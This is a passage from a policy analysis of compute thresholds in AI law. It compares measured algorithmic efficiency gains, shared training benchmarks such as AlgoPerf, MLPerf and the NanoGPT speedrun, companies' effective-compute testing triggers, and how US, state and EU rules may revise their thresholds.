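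| Using the AdamW optimizer instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Encoding word positions by rotation instead of by fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Using a newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Changing the learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and together the changes achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four design choices at once to imitate a 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but they measured only 1.33-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the Model T because the rest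 of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured figures come from curves fitted to many runs, and individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 and 5.9 instead of 7.9. But Patel and Han's experiments, described in the second section, show a similar shortfall. Multiplying their gains of 3.7 from recipes and 12.0 from data gives 44. Their direct comparison of the full 2019 and 2025 combinations found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years.

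A regulator therefore can't calculate a developer's efficiency gain from a list of its techniques. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a 21.7-fold gain would have to report training runs starting at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and one with a 7.9-fold gain would have to report them starting at 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Some developers' runs would fall between those figures, and only a test of the complete recipe could show whether they should report.

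### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results from each family. The reducible loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093 for transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as method B's did in the two-curve example. The gaps of 7.9 and 29 times in the third section are for reducible losses of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3, as before) and 2.5.

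The larger gap probably already involves some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs close to 10^18 FLOP to reach the lower loss, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed an earlier version of the paper, puts the paper's LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP.

Most other changes helped about equally at every scale tested. The 2017-style transformer, for example, had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one's −0.093. The important exception was the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of that switch from published formulas rather than by training models. The calculated gain stays below tenfold over much of the range that developers have used but keeps growing at larger scales.

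To compare their results with the 22,000-fold gain estimated from published models, they extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is the 2023 value on a trend for notable models in general, not for the top-performing ones, whose compute grew faster. The total gain at that scale has three parts:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla rule
- 2.6 times from everything else, including an assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs

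Together these come to about 3,360. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations would come to only about 20. Developers with large budgets have therefore gained far more from them than small developers.

The total is very sensitive to the slopes. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, the estimate from published models, so the experiments can't show that the estimate is wrong. They do offer another explanation for it, which is that much of the progress that seemed to come from new algorithms may have come from a few old ones that helped more as developers used more compute.

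Ho finds this plausible but calls the extrapolation "heroic". The version he reviewed extended its curves by five orders of magnitude, and the tendency of gains to grow with scale might change over that range. He also objects that the paper included no experiments on data or post-training, and that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than algorithms that need more compute to produce gains. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their experiments were small and incomplete, and say that researchers have spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers.

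If the pattern does hold, a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimates of progress imply, because developers below the cap couldn't use the full gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version's figures to estimate that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path of growing compute, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

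### How the reference can create or erase progress

These curves explain the result from Gundlach and colleagues in the second section, where the gain of the same mixture-of-experts models grew by 63% a year against an LSTM and by 0% against a dense transformer, which uses its whole network for every token. In this comparison, developers keep the same design and only train larger versions, with compute growing about fourfold a year, as it has historically. An LSTM falls further behind the mixture-of-experts design at each larger scale, while a dense transformer benefits from extra compute as much as that design does.

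The models are the same in both cases, and nobody has invented anything. The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs.

A regulator should change the raw compute threshold for reporting only when methods change, not in response to that growth. If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and the regulator divides it by 1.63 each year to match the gain against an LSTM, it will fall to 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. The law will then cover weaker models than its drafters intended, although no developer has become more efficient at any given scale.

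The 0% figure depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs are always twice as efficient as dense ones. Gundlach and colleagues took that number from earlier papers and did not test it. Forethought cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, one of about 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other of about 20 times at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If either is right, efficiency would still falsely appear to rise against a recent reference such as a dense transformer, though probably more slowly than against an LSTM.

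### Techniques that look bad in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tried to sort techniques into those that help at any scale and those that need a lot of compute. They trained nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, running each model for 50,000 steps. They measured the gain as the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed.

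| Technique | Expected to need scale? | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of those tokens, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory. Both made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one close to the baseline. A regulator that tested only the smaller model would have judged sparse attention to be half as efficient as ordinary attention.

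These results are suggestive at best, because two model sizes are too few to establish a trend and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training well before the roughly 600,000 steps that a full-size nanoGPT needs. Their results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention techniques reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain above 1, but the reported gains are slightly below 1.

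In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, the combined gain from techniques that were supposed to work at any scale also changed with model size, falling from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, the gain would soon disappear, although Gundlach and colleagues found much steadier gains from similar components. Multiplying the separate gains that Sanderson and colleagues measured for each technique gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, only slightly above the measured combined gains.

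FlashAttention is a useful check on the accounting because it does almost the same arithmetic as standard attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its gain was 1.00. Counting chip-hours instead of operations would have made this look like a large improvement in the method.

### Speedups that come from a weak baseline

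Optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, have had the most careful testing. AdamW has been the usual choice for language models. Researchers have proposed many replacements and often claim that these are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

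They found that many earlier papers had compared a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW that used settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have appeared to double efficiency without being any better than AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues then tuned every optimizer in the same way, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best included Muon and SOAP, which treat the parameters of each layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each parameter separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, after the longest training runs, the Muon model averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.15. A fitted curve predicted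 that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Other researchers dispute that the advantage must shrink. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To get this result, they had to adjust the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters) by a formula as the models grew. The advantage quickly vanished when they kept the settings fixed. Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size when they scaled its settings by a rule that works well for AdamW.

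*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, partly supports them. It again found a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a modified version that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant gained 20–30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. At least part of the earlier decline seems to come from how researchers controlled the parameters' size, not from an inherent limit of Muon.

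The largest tests also count against the prediction for 7 billion parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia report that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters (about 8 billion active for each token) trained on trillions of tokens. Part of the advantage came from batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. Developers want large batches because they let more chips work at once, but a small test can't use batches that large, because a model trained on 20 billion tokens would get only 200 adjustments.

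Batch size may also explain why another study ranked the optimizers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars outperformed Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to that study's smaller batches, which had at most 100,000 tokens in its most thoroughly tuned tests, compared with at least 400,000 in their own.

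The dispute over Muon matters less for a compute threshold than the mistake that started it, a weak AdamW baseline. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a 1.1-fold gain sets the reporting trigger at 9.1 × 10^25 and a 1.4-fold gain sets it at 7.1 × 10^25. An AdamW reference only half as efficient as it should be would halve either figure. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number format. It recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget.

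Uneven tuning is harder to detect when it gets worse with scale, because it then looks like a gain that grows or shrinks. This may affect the comparison of LSTMs with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each architecture, but in short trials with 5% of the usual amount of data. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that short trials can be misleading, since the ranking of optimizers may change as the learning rate falls toward the end of training. Nobody has shown that this affected the LSTM results, and only a large error could explain a 29-fold gap. But even a small error in the slope would greatly change the extrapolated results.

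### What a regulator could afford to test

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour, as assumed in the fourth section, and runs at half its rated speed. The table applies the same price per FLOP to smaller runs. Small models usually use chips less efficiently, so the lowest figures are underestimates.

| Compute per run | Approximate cost | Experiments near this scale | What could mislead a regulator |
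|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 11 cents | Gundlach and colleagues | Gains that grow with compute are still small |
| 10^19 FLOP | $11 | Patel and Han | Newer recipes and datasets can look worse than old ones |
| 10^21 FLOP | $1,100 | Wen, Hall and colleagues | Tuning errors can exceed the gain, and batches are small |
| 10^23 FLOP | $112,000 | Khona and colleagues | Thorough tuning is expensive |
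| 10^26 FLOP | $112 million | None of these | Too expensive to repeat |

The case in the second row has real examples. At 10^19 FLOP, Patel and Han found that the recipe of GPT-NeoX, a later open model, did worse than GPT-2's. The Pile, a large and varied dataset, also did much worse than an older, smaller dataset of web pages. They suspect noise explains the NeoX result and expect the Pile to do better than the older dataset at larger scales.

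Each method needs tuning, so one run is never enough, but many runs are cheap at the smallest scales. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older Nvidia V100 chips. Fifty runs at 10^21 FLOP would cost about $56,000, and ten at 10^23 FLOP would cost about $1.1 million. A well-funded regulator could pay for both, but each of the largest runs would still use only a thousandth as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP threshold.

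Small mistakes grow over that distance. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% error in loss can mean a 40% error in estimated compute. Suppose a regulator measures a gain at two scales, 100 times apart, and draws a straight line through them on a logarithmic graph. If the measurement at the larger scale is 40% too high, the error at 10^26 FLOP depends on where the tests were:

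- With tests at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, the estimated gain is about 4.5 times too high.
- With tests at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, it is about 2.3 times too high.

A third scale between them would help the regulator notice that something was wrong. Choosing a reference that scales much like the methods developers now use would also help. If a regulator measured a modern transformer's gain at 10^17 FLOP and assumed it was constant, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that its estimate at 10^26 FLOP would be wrong by a factor of about 330 with an LSTM as the reference, and about 2.4 with the 2017-style transformer.

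Even a good series of tests could mismeasure the gain from better data. Small models benefit a lot from carefully filtered text, but Patel and Han suspect that large ones have enough capacity to learn from worse text as well. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text many times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Tests at 10^19 FLOP may therefore overstate the gain for a model near the threshold.

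For reinforcement learning, by contrast, small-scale tests would probably understate the gain. A model learns from its successful attempts, so one that is too weak to solve any of the problems has nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably works better at larger scales, but knows of no experiment that measures how its gain changes with compute. A test on a small model might show no benefit from a technique that accounts for much of a frontier model's ability. None of the training experiments described here included post-training.

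## Benchmarks and company policies that already use a baseline

Researchers already maintain shared baselines for AI training, mostly to compare hardware or find better methods. Some AI companies have also used growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Both groups had to choose a reference, decide what counted as an improvement and update their rules, though neither did so to support a legal threshold.

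### AlgoPerf

MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, presents it as a way to escape "the cycle of hype and abandonment" around new algorithms. Entrants can change the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the selection of data and how training adjusts the parameters, but not the model, the dataset or the performance target. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organizers run every entry on machines with eight Nvidia V100 chips.

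Each entry has to train eight models. Two classify images, two recognize speech, and the other four predict ad clicks, reconstruct MRI scans, predict molecular properties and translate text. Each model has a target score and a time limit.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, which had two sets of tuning rules. Under "external tuning", an entrant supplies one range of settings for all eight models. The organizers try five combinations on each model and keep the fastest time. They do this five times and take the median. Under "self-tuning", the algorithm must find its own settings, and the time it spends on this counts as training time. The reference under both sets of rules was NadamW, a close relative of AdamW.

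The external-tuning winner, Distributed Shampoo, took about 28% less time than the reference on average, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, took 8% less, making it about 1.08 times as fast, and no other self-tuning entry beat the reference. These margins are modest, like those in the careful optimizer comparisons in the previous section, and they vary by task. Based on the published running times, Distributed Shampoo trained the molecular model 2.3 times as fast as the reference, but one of the speech models only 1.05 times as fast.

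With only five tries at finding good settings, both NadamW, the reference, and Distributed Shampoo missed the target for ResNet-50, an image classifier, in most of their repetitions. The 28% figure assumes that both reached it just after time ran out. The organizers had set the targets with their own searches for good settings, and the search may have suited ResNet-50 unusually well. A regulator would have the same problem if it tuned the reference extensively to set a score and then allowed less tuning in later comparisons.

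Software can also distort the results. Entrants could use either of two frameworks, JAX or PyTorch. Before the organizers optimized the code, the frameworks' speeds could differ by as much as 60%, which is more than the winning margin. Afterward, most differences were within 12%.

Scoring took about 49,000 hours on the eight-chip machines. Before the deadline for entries, the organizers had saved computation by cutting tuning trials from 20 to 5 and the time limits for the speech models by 40%, which meant setting slightly easier targets. For future rounds, Kasimbeg and colleagues propose newer hardware, fewer repetitions and perhaps a modern language model, which the first competition lacked.

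They would also drop the surprise task variants, which the organizers chose only after entries were final, because running them took a lot of resources and barely changed the rankings. A regulator might want to keep such variants, since developers would have more to gain from tailoring a model to a known test.

Some of the organizers also competed. Several people who co-wrote the results paper had entries, and one was on the winning team. MLCommons made the working group's chairs and their employers ineligible for prize money but still published their results.

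### MLPerf Training

AlgoPerf compares algorithms on fixed hardware. In the Closed division of MLPerf Training, also from MLCommons, entrants must use the reference implementation's model, and they compete on how quickly their hardware and software can train it to a set quality. An Open division allows other models.

Because the Closed division is meant to compare systems, MLCommons removes apparent gains in learning efficiency. Dell Technologies explains that a checker compares each entry with reference runs to catch any that learn in fewer passes through the data. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page for MLPerf describes how it lengthens the official times of such entries. If the reference needs ten passes and an entry reaches the target in eight passes and 40 minutes, its official time becomes 50 minutes. Otherwise, a lucky run or a small change to the method could look like a faster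 chip. Entrants also have limited freedom to tune. In one language-model task, according to AMD, they could adjust only the batch size, learning rate and length of the warm-up.

The quality target also gives MLPerf a simple way to handle number formats. Entrants in the June 2026 round used several versions of 4-bit arithmetic, and nobody had to decide how much a 4-bit operation should count. If a format makes each step faster but the model learns less per step, the time to reach the target reflects both effects.

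MLCommons publishes results about twice a year and regularly replaces tasks. The table pairs some retired reference models with later ones for similar tasks.

| Retired reference model | Last version of MLPerf | Later reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DLRM (recommendation) | 2.1 | DLRM-dcnv2 |
| GPT-3 (language) | 4.1 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| BERT-large (language) | 5.0 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (image generation) | 5.0 | FLUX.1 |

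MLCommons' results page lists the last version of each task but doesn't explain why the task ended. The reasons for adding tasks are clearer. In June 2026, version 6.0 added two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B. In MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), a reissued press release, working group co-chair Shriya Rishab says all the major new generative models of the past two years used sparse computation, in which only part of the network processes each token. Rishab also calls two of DeepSeek-V3's techniques "now standard in the industry".

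That is close to the judgment a regulator would make when revising a baseline. MLCommons relies on a panel of experts to make it, and the release doesn't specify what share of models or developers must use a technique before it counts as standard. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the working group that writes the reference implementations and rules has members from across the industry. MLCommons invites the companies that submit results to join, which brings in expertise but also lets companies influence the tests on which they compete.

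MLPerf keeps a separate series of results for each task, so it does not have to restate earlier results when it changes a reference model. Version 6.0 kept Llama 3.1 405B alongside DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B to its target in 7.07 minutes and DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 2.02 minutes, using 8,192 chips each time. The 3.5-fold difference in time is not an efficiency gain, because the tasks have different targets and Nvidia used a newer type of chip for DeepSeek-V3.

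### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public dataset. Keller Jordan hosts the code in a public repository. Each record is a version of the training code that beats the previous best time, and the next entrant can start from it, so each record becomes the new baseline.

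The original program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which brought the time down to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported a further reduction from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, making the program about 35 times as fast as the original.

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A regulator that updated its baseline on a fixed schedule could find almost no change at one revision and a large one at the next.

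The 35-fold figure depends on the choice of reference. Code that matches the June record has a gain of 35 over the 2024 program but only 1.03 over the previous record. A regulator that adopted each new record as its reference without restating the threshold would loosen its rule 35-fold, mostly in small steps.

Much of the improvement also came from a weak starting point. METR classified the records by the origin of their ideas and attributed a speedup of 6.7 times to imported techniques, 3.0 times to adapted ones and only 1.6 times to ideas invented in the speedrun. Early contributors were mostly catching up with methods that leading researchers already used. If a baseline starts below standard practice, progress measured against it will be rapid for a while, even if the best developers have not improved.

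Another complication is that the contest measures time, so software that runs the same number of operations faster counts as an improvement. METR cites two analyses that start from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. One finds a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, and the other finds a roughly 75-fold fall in cost. But both estimate that efficiency per FLOP grew by a factor of only about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30 to 40 over seven years. A compute threshold should count only this smaller gain in efficiency per FLOP.

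At their full rated 16-bit speed, eight H100s can carry out about 6 × 10^17 operations in 77 seconds, less than a hundred-millionth of 10^26. METR warns that methods that work on a model this small may not help at the frontier. But some do, such as the optimizer Muon, which came from the third record and was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Open code makes errors easier to find, but finding them can still take a long time. One of the AI systems credited with a record found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. If a legal baseline contained such a bug, fixing it would make the baseline more efficient and so lower every developer's measured gain.

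The speedrun has also had a dispute over credit. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by AI agents on a separate track, where entrants mainly change the optimizer and its settings to reduce the number of training steps. The agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A critic whose posts Trendshift collected replied that the agents had internet access and had copied nearly all their improvements from people's records and pending submissions. The dispute matters for judging how well AI systems do research, but it matters less for a baseline, because the code reached the target in fewer steps regardless of who had the ideas.

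### Who decides, and who wants a high score

| | AlgoPerf | MLPerf Training (Closed division) | NanoGPT speedrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed | Hardware, models, data and targets | Model, data and target | Hardware and target |
| Main thing compared | Training algorithms | Hardware and software | Complete training programs |
| Who decides | An MLCommons working group | An MLCommons working group and expert panel | The repository's maintainers |
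| When the reference changes | Between competitions, if at all | At some of the twice-yearly rounds | With every record |

All three show that people from competing organizations can agree on a detailed reference and update it. But they had favorable conditions. Entrants volunteer, and AlgoPerf and the speedrun publish their code. Entrants also want to look efficient, so the organizers mainly have to guard against exaggerated results.

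A developer near a compute threshold would want its method to look inefficient, because a smaller efficiency gain means lower effective compute. MLPerf's checker looks for entries that learn suspiciously fast, but a regulator would have to look for the opposite, which is harder to detect because a developer can easily use bad settings or withhold its best method. These benchmarks can't show how well a baseline would work with unwilling participants. Their stakes are also lower, because an entrant may lose a ranking or a prize over a mistaken reference, but its legal duties don't change.

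### Effective compute in company policies

Three AI companies adopted effective compute for a different purpose, which was to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. Each chose how much effective compute could grow before new tests were required, so that testing would happen often enough to notice a problem during development.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are ...". Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. The definition didn't name a reference algorithm or give a date after which a technique would count as an improvement.

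OpenAI committed to running evaluations "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase" or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Larsen quotes this commitment and notes that OpenAI didn't define effective compute (the second section covers Larsen's criticism of the term). Google DeepMind set its threshold at a sixfold increase.

Companies would have to test at quite different rates under these triggers. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, in line with the estimates in the fifth section. Effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, and a company would have to test about every two months under a twofold trigger, every four months under a fourfold one and every five and a half months under a sixfold one. But without a common definition, the lowest trigger isn't necessarily the strictest, because a company could choose a measure on which its models improve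 slowly.

A growth trigger avoids part of the rebasing problem. If a new reference method is four times as efficient as the old one at every scale, the effective compute of both the old and the new model falls by a factor of four, and the ratio between them stays the same. A company can therefore manage without a permanent reference as long as gains don't depend on scale. The choice of reference still matters when they do. In the two-curve example from the second section, a fourfold increase measured against method A is only a 3.2-fold increase measured against method B, which would not trigger Anthropic's tests.

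Anthropic combined its fourfold interval with a safety buffer. Its tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still six times below the dangerous level in effective compute. A model just short of the warning level at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, so it would still be below the dangerous level. This left room for an error of only a factor of 1.5 (6 divided by 4) in measuring the growth.

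The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but redefined a *K*-fold increase as an improvement equivalent to "scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic planned to measure this during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. Anthropic still did not specify which model was the baseline. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

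The policy did specify that new models be compared with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. This keeps a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If four successive models each improve 1.5-fold on the one before, none reaches the trigger when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth is about a fivefold improvement on the last model tested.

Anthropic also had no way to express progress in post-training as effective compute. Instead, it scheduled a full assessment whenever six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A regulator can add a similar time limit to a compute trigger without solving the measurement problem, but the limit only determines when a new test is due and doesn't measure how much capability has risen.

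Anthropic's page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026), includes a review of the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It admitted that it couldn't confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts. Some tests also left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

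Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal. But on many benchmarks, leaving out step-by-step reasoning could use up the whole buffer, given the more than ninefold gain that Davidson and colleagues estimated.

Anthropic later replaced this trigger with a looser one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still included a preliminary assessment before full testing, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the new version, Anthropic must now discuss how a model affects its risk analysis if the model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last published Risk Report. This wording is easier to apply to models improved through post-training, but it is harder for outsiders to check because it has no number and depends on the company's judgment.

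The 2026 policy contains a new baseline for the speed of AI research. One of its capability thresholds refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The dates specified the period but not what to measure, and readers pointed out that the threshold could mean either faster growth in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant faster growth in capabilities.

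One weakness of these policies as a model for regulation is that each company chose its own measure, tested its own models and could rewrite the rule. Anthropic's willingness to publish its lapses is useful evidence, but a developer facing a fine might disclose less. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports. These reviews could improve the evidence but would not make Anthropic's measurements comparable with another company's.

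A company can also tolerate a rougher measure than a regulator can. If Anthropic mistook a threefold increase for a fourfold one, it would test a model sooner than necessary. If a regulator made the same error in applying a legal threshold, it could impose duties on a developer that should be exempt, and that developer could challenge the regulator's choice of baseline in court.

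## Who sets and revises the figures in AI law

Anthropic could rewrite its own trigger at any time, but only someone with the legal authority to do so can change a threshold in law. No government is known to have revised a compute threshold that was in force. Most of these laws provide for revision, but they assign it to very different people and give them little guidance.

### The American rules

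President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26 operations as a placeholder reporting threshold. It required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the heads of several other departments, define the technical conditions for reporting, and update them regularly, but it set no criteria for updates. Because "technical conditions" is a broad term, the Secretary could probably have adjusted the threshold for efficiency without going to Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure at 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

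California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, leaves changes to the 10^26 figure to the legislature, because the figure is part of the statute's definition of a frontier model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions so that they still describe models and developers at the frontier. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, and favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify.

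Those preferences count against an efficiency baseline, which is complicated, hard to apply before training and hard for outsiders to check. But if efficient developers can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, raw compute does worse at the statute's main aim of covering frontier models. By Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training runs, given four weeks before the department's first deadline, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside California's definition, although a single larger model would be enough to bring the company under the law.

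New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses the figure of 10^26 operations in its definitions. The version the legislature passed in June made a rough allowance for one efficient technique, distillation. That version covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute, even if the total was far below 10^26 operations. An allowance like this needs no baseline, but lawmakers have to anticipate each technique separately.

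The AI diffusion rule, a set of export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, restricted exports of model weights (a trained model's parameters) for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. There is little point in restricting such a closed model when anyone can download a better one. Because of this exemption, the controls would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

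This resembles an efficiency baseline, but the reference is a published model instead of a training method, which has the advantage that anyone can test it. Officials would still need a way to measure "less powerful". Suppose the best open model had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If power meant training compute, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be exempt even if its developer's methods were five times as efficient. If power meant performance, officials would need agreed tests. Under either measure, a single company could loosen the controls for everyone by publishing a strong model.

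If compute was the measure, the exemption would not have mattered at first. Erben and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Open models would have had to use more than 2.6 times that much compute before the exemption had any effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

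### The EU's revision clause

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. According to Recital 111, which explains the article's purpose, the threshold is an initial one, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these rules, should consult scientists, industry and civil society. Neither passage sets a review date or a formula for a new threshold.

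The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, an early set of questions and answers, says the Commission "may update the threshold" and could also add others. Its later *General FAQ* says the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary". The stronger wording makes little practical difference as long as the Commission itself decides what is necessary.

The Commission changes the number by adopting a delegated act, which doesn't require the EU's legislators to pass a new law. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If either objects, the change fails. They can also revoke the Commission's power. The power runs for five years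 from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes the renewal.

Even without an objection, the waiting period is long compared with the pace of progress. Suppose the Commission sets the right threshold for a fixed level of capability on the day it adopts the act. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess in the fifth section, the threshold will be 1.8 times too high after three months and 3.2 times too high after six. If efficiency grows threefold a year, it will be 1.3 and 1.7 times too high. The Commission could instead set the threshold it expects to be right on the day the act takes effect, or perhaps adopt a schedule of thresholds in advance. It has not yet used the power, so nobody knows whether the Parliament and the Council would accept either approach.

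It is also unclear whether a delegated act could introduce an efficiency baseline. Article 51 refers to the computation "used for" a model's training, while effective compute includes operations that nobody carried out. The Commission can plainly amend the threshold by replacing 10^25 with another number, but its power may not extend to changing what the number measures. It would be safer to keep the raw threshold and add effective compute as an indicator, because Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators it uses to identify high-impact capabilities.

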